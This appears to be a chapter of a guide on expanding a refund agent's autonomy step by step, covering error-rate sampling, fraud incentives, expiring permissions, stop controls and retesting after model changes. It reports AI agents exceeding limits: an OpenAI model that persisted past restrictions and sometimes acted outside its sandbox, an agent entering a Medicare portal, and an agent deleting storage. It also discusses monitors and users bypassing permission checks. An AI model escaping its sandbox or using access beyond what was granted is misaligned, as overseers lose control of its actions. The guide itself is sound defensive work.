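If reviewers find no serious errors in the 600 cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. If they find one, the upper limit rises to about 0.8%, and the shop would need about 950 cases in total, with no second error, to get back to 0.5%. The shop has to decide beforehand how it will handle an error, because restarting the count after each one would have the same flaw as rerunning a failed security test.

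As in the release tests, the cases have to be independent, so 200 claims from one crushed delivery of cups count as little more than one case.

The reviewer should also be independent of the agent. An employee who sees a completed draft and an "approve" button may not look for the mistake. In the experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 testers, people rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If refund reviewers also caught only 13.6% of serious errors, 600 apparently clean cases would mean much less:

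```
3 / (600 × 0.136) ≈ 3.7%
```

Refund staff may do better than those testers. To find out, the shop can add drafts that contain known mistakes to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the reviewers catch. For the 600 cases, a second employee can decide the refund from the customer's messages and the order record, without seeing the draft. A program then compares the two decisions.

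An error rate of 0.5% may be good enough for small refunds. The expected loss on a $50 refund is at most 25 cents, while manual approval costs $1.50 if an employee costs $30 an hour and takes three minutes. This comparison only holds while the error rate stays the same, and a higher cap can change that rate.

### Why good results on small refunds don't carry over to large ones

The 0.5% limit applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. Most refunds under $20 might be for a broken cup or a late birthday card, while refunds near $100 might involve a coffee machine with a missing part, a return without its serial number or an order that the customer paid for with two cards. An agent can handle 600 small refunds in a row correctly without having met any of the problems that come with larger ones.

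Raising the cap also changes who tries to deceive the agent. Suppose a fraudster spends $15 per attempt on an account and a convincing real order, and half the attempts succeed. With a $20 cap, each attempt brings in $10 on average and loses $5, but with a $50 cap it brings in $25 and makes a $10 profit. The higher cap therefore attracts people who don't appear in any of the earlier data. Some may also have made small, honest claims for months to build a good record, so the shop shouldn't raise a customer's cap automatically after a few uneventful refunds.

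The step to $50 therefore needs its own 600 reviewed cases of $20 to $50, which the drafts can supply, and new attack tests with stories that suit more expensive goods. At eight such refunds a day, collecting the cases takes 75 days. The shop could instead accept 300 cases and an error limit of 1%, and halve the hourly rate so that less money is at risk. If only five refunds a month fall between $90 and $100, collecting 600 would take ten years, so staff should keep approving rare refunds like these.

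OpenAI met the same problem with task duration. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes found ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI discovered this behavior during limited internal use, after its existing tests had missed it.

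### How OpenAI restored access

Only a limited group inside OpenAI was using the model, under company monitoring. After seeing several failures, OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. A new monitor reviews the whole series of actions instead of each action alone, and can pause the session and alert the user.

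OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access for employees. When it published its report several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious attempts succeed in getting around the safeguards.

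The shop can copy the order of these steps. After a failure at the $50 step, it should pause, write a new test based on that failure, replay the old cases and return to the smaller group of customers. OpenAI's evidence for the result is weaker. It gives no counts, and a replayed model doesn't always try the same action again, so a replay without a failure can be luck. Finding no problems also depends on how well the company can detect them. When OpenAI published the report, it had not yet noticed that one of its agents had entered the Australian Medicare portal during an evaluation in June.

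### Official advice on expanding access

In May 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends progressive deployment, in which organizations increase an agent's access and independence in phases and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand its scope and when to roll it back. People have to make these decisions. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move itself on to riskier work or change its own permissions.

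The guidance is more cautious than the shop's plan in limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. A $20 refund probably counts as low-risk, but the agencies give no amounts, error rates or numbers of cases, so the shop has to set its own thresholds and be able to defend them.

The SANS Institute and AWS advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behavior before tuning the rules that detect anomalies, according to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance. For the shop, this would mean collecting data on a month of ordinary refunds before deciding how many in ten minutes should trigger an alarm. Completing the 30 days does not entitle the agent to more access. The hard limits have to be in place from the start, because the agent is already running while the shop collects the data.

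AWS's *Agentic security* also describes stages, from simple chat agents to teams of agents that delegate work to one another. Each stage inherits all the security requirements of the earlier ones. The stages describe a system's complexity, so the shop can't use them to decide when to move from $20 to $50.

Software developers have long released changes to a few users first, a practice called a canary release. Much of the case for doing the same with agents rests on that experience, though some parts have direct evidence. Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions human approvers miss, and OpenAI's limited release exposed failures that its tests had not. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of agents released in steps with agents released all at once, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

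Experience with staged software rollouts may also transfer imperfectly. A faulty new version of a web page often crashes or slows down, which monitoring can detect within minutes, but a wrong refund produces a normal receipt. Raising a refund cap can also attract new attackers, while moving a program from 5% of users to 50% usually doesn't. The loss limit is more reliable because it depends only on the wrapper's rules and the time needed to stop payments.

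### How Claude Code users extend autonomy

Individual users often widen an agent's scope without an entry test. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's February 2026 data on Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

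Anthropic interprets these figures as showing that trust builds gradually. But its text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have just been changing the settings to suit their preferences. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before their 750th session. The figures therefore aren't evidence that the agent has earned the permissions users give it.

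According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without a prompt. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. Clicking "don't ask again" widens several dimensions of the tool's scope at once, because it removes human review for an unlimited number of calls with no end date.

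Supervising an agent by interrupting it works better for programming than for issuing refunds, because a developer can often undo a bad edit, while an employee can't easily recover money the agent has already paid out.

Anthropic extended Claude Code's auto mode more gradually, first testing it internally and with outside attackers. When auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, it remained optional for business customers on other plans, to give their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. However, its published safety results for auto mode come from Claude Code. An app that handles email or calendars will face different mistakes and attackers, so it needs its own evidence, as the shop's larger refunds do.

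### Restrictions that never arrive

A company could instead give an agent broad access at first and cut it back after learning what the agent needs. The Illumio survey in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* suggests that many companies have started this way. Of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said their organizations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what the agent may do, the lowest share for any option.

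Illumio sells products that restrict access, so it benefits from these answers. The survey also didn't measure how often companies later add the restrictions they postponed. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, says "that day rarely comes", because nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful. This is his opinion, but it fits the argument for default deny, because nobody complains about an unnecessary permission.

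Nandakumara advises companies that already run agents to start with the one that can reach the data whose loss would harm them most, list the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. AWS tells developers to set up fine-grained access on the first day, before they finish a prototype.

### Permissions that expire

The shop can make removal the default by giving every permission an end date. The record for the last step might be:

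```
{
  "grant": "refund_auto_50",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "customers": "pilot_500",
  "max_amount_cents": 5000,
  "max_per_hour": 20,
  "review": "afterwards",
  "tested_with": {
    "model": "support-model-2026-09",
    "prompt": "v14",
    "tool_definition": "9f2c41d8..."
  },
  "expires_at": "2027-01-05T09:00:00Z",
  "fallback": "refund_draft"
}
```

The wrapper reads this record before each refund. After 5 January it stops paying automatically and turns the agent's calls into drafts, as the `fallback` field specifies. Customers still get their refunds, but more slowly. The grant's owner has to review recent errors before renewing it. An expiry date shortly after Christmas could leave staff with many returns to handle just as automatic refunds stop, so the shop might move the review to early December.

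In a survey by the vendor Delinea, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. In the survey by Cequence Security, organizations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those pilots left behind credentials that nobody cleaned up. Expiry dates would have ended that access automatically.

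### Removing what the agent doesn't use

Within a live grant, the logs can show which permissions the agent no longer needs:

```
candidates for removal = permissions granted − permissions used in 90 days
```

The same comparison works for amounts and rates. If the agent issued eight refunds in its busiest hour in three months, an hourly limit of 20 is more than it needs, and lowering the limit to ten halves the largest possible hourly loss.

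An agent's logs don't always show which permissions it needs. The agent may use a permission only for product recalls, which happen once a year, so the shop should require staff approval for that permission before deciding to delete it. An agent may also use access it shouldn't have. The PocketOS agent used its token to delete storage, and a program that kept every permission in the log would have kept that one. The *Aletheia* method reruns a task without a permission, which can show whether the agent needed it.

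Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, thinks this problem differs from the way employees slowly accumulate permissions. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he points out that one agent may work for several people with different permissions and may create another agent for part of the task. The shop therefore has to log the person and task behind each call, as well as the agent's name, to know whose work depends on a permission.

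Removing a permission changes the agent, so the regression suite needs to be run then too. The agent may fail at a task it used to complete, or it may use a broader tool that someone forgot to remove.

### Stopping the agent quickly

Revoking an agent's credential may not stop the agent immediately. Some services check a token's signature without checking with the authorization server that the token is still valid, so they keep accepting it until it expires. According to Help Net Security's article on the Delinea survey, some organizations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session. The agent may continue to act in the meantime.

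The quickest way to stop refunds is a setting that the wrapper checks immediately before every payment, including retries. Without the check on retries, a refund that timed out just before the stop could still go out a minute later. If a payment's outcome is unknown, the wrapper should leave the case as pending, and an employee can check with the payment service. The shop should then revoke the tokens, end the sessions of the agent and any sub-agents, and cancel unused approvals. The agent must not be able to access the setting or edit the logs that the investigation will need.

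According to Help Net Security, the SANS and AWS guidance recommends acting on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions, blocking outgoing connections, disabling tools while preserving the system's state, and restricting data while logging more. Circuit breakers, programs that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, can act before a person has confirmed the problem. For the shop, a false alarm means a few hours of slower refunds, which is usually less harmful than waiting for confirmation.

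Not all companies have these controls ready. Woollacott's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit. To manage the risk from agents, 49% of organizations said they disabled identities or revoked tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment the agent ran in. Only 33% changed access policies in real time, the method that would let the shop stop refunds while still answering delivery questions.

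The shop should practice stopping refunds. An employee starts a series of test refunds, another person triggers the stop, and they record how long after the stop the last payment would have gone out. The shop then adds this delay to the time it needs to notice a problem, and uses the total in the loss calculation instead of the assumed six hours.

### When the model, prompt or tool changes

The 600 clean cases apply to only one combination of model, prompt and tool, which the grant records in its `tested_with` field. Even a small change can affect behavior. Parkinson and colleagues made one model escalate more often just by adding response times to its tool descriptions. If the agent starts with a different combination, the wrapper falls back to drafts until someone has repeated the tests. This check can't detect a change that a supplier makes without a new version name, so the shop should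 use fixed model versions where the supplier offers them and run a few known cases every day.

After a small correction to the prompt, the shop can run the regression suite and the replayed cases with both versions and compare the results task by task. If nothing is worse, it can return to the $50 step after a few days of full review. A new model should go through shadow runs and drafts again. This takes less time than the first round because the shop now has hundreds of real refunds with independently checked answers and can replay them overnight. Live drafts are still needed because the replays contain no answers to new questions from the agent.

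The shop has to rerun its security tests even if the new model is better at refunds. OpenAI's older models gave up when they hit a restriction, so testing them couldn't show whether the restriction would hold against a model that kept trying. The shop's wrapper may also have a gap that no earlier model was persistent enough to find.
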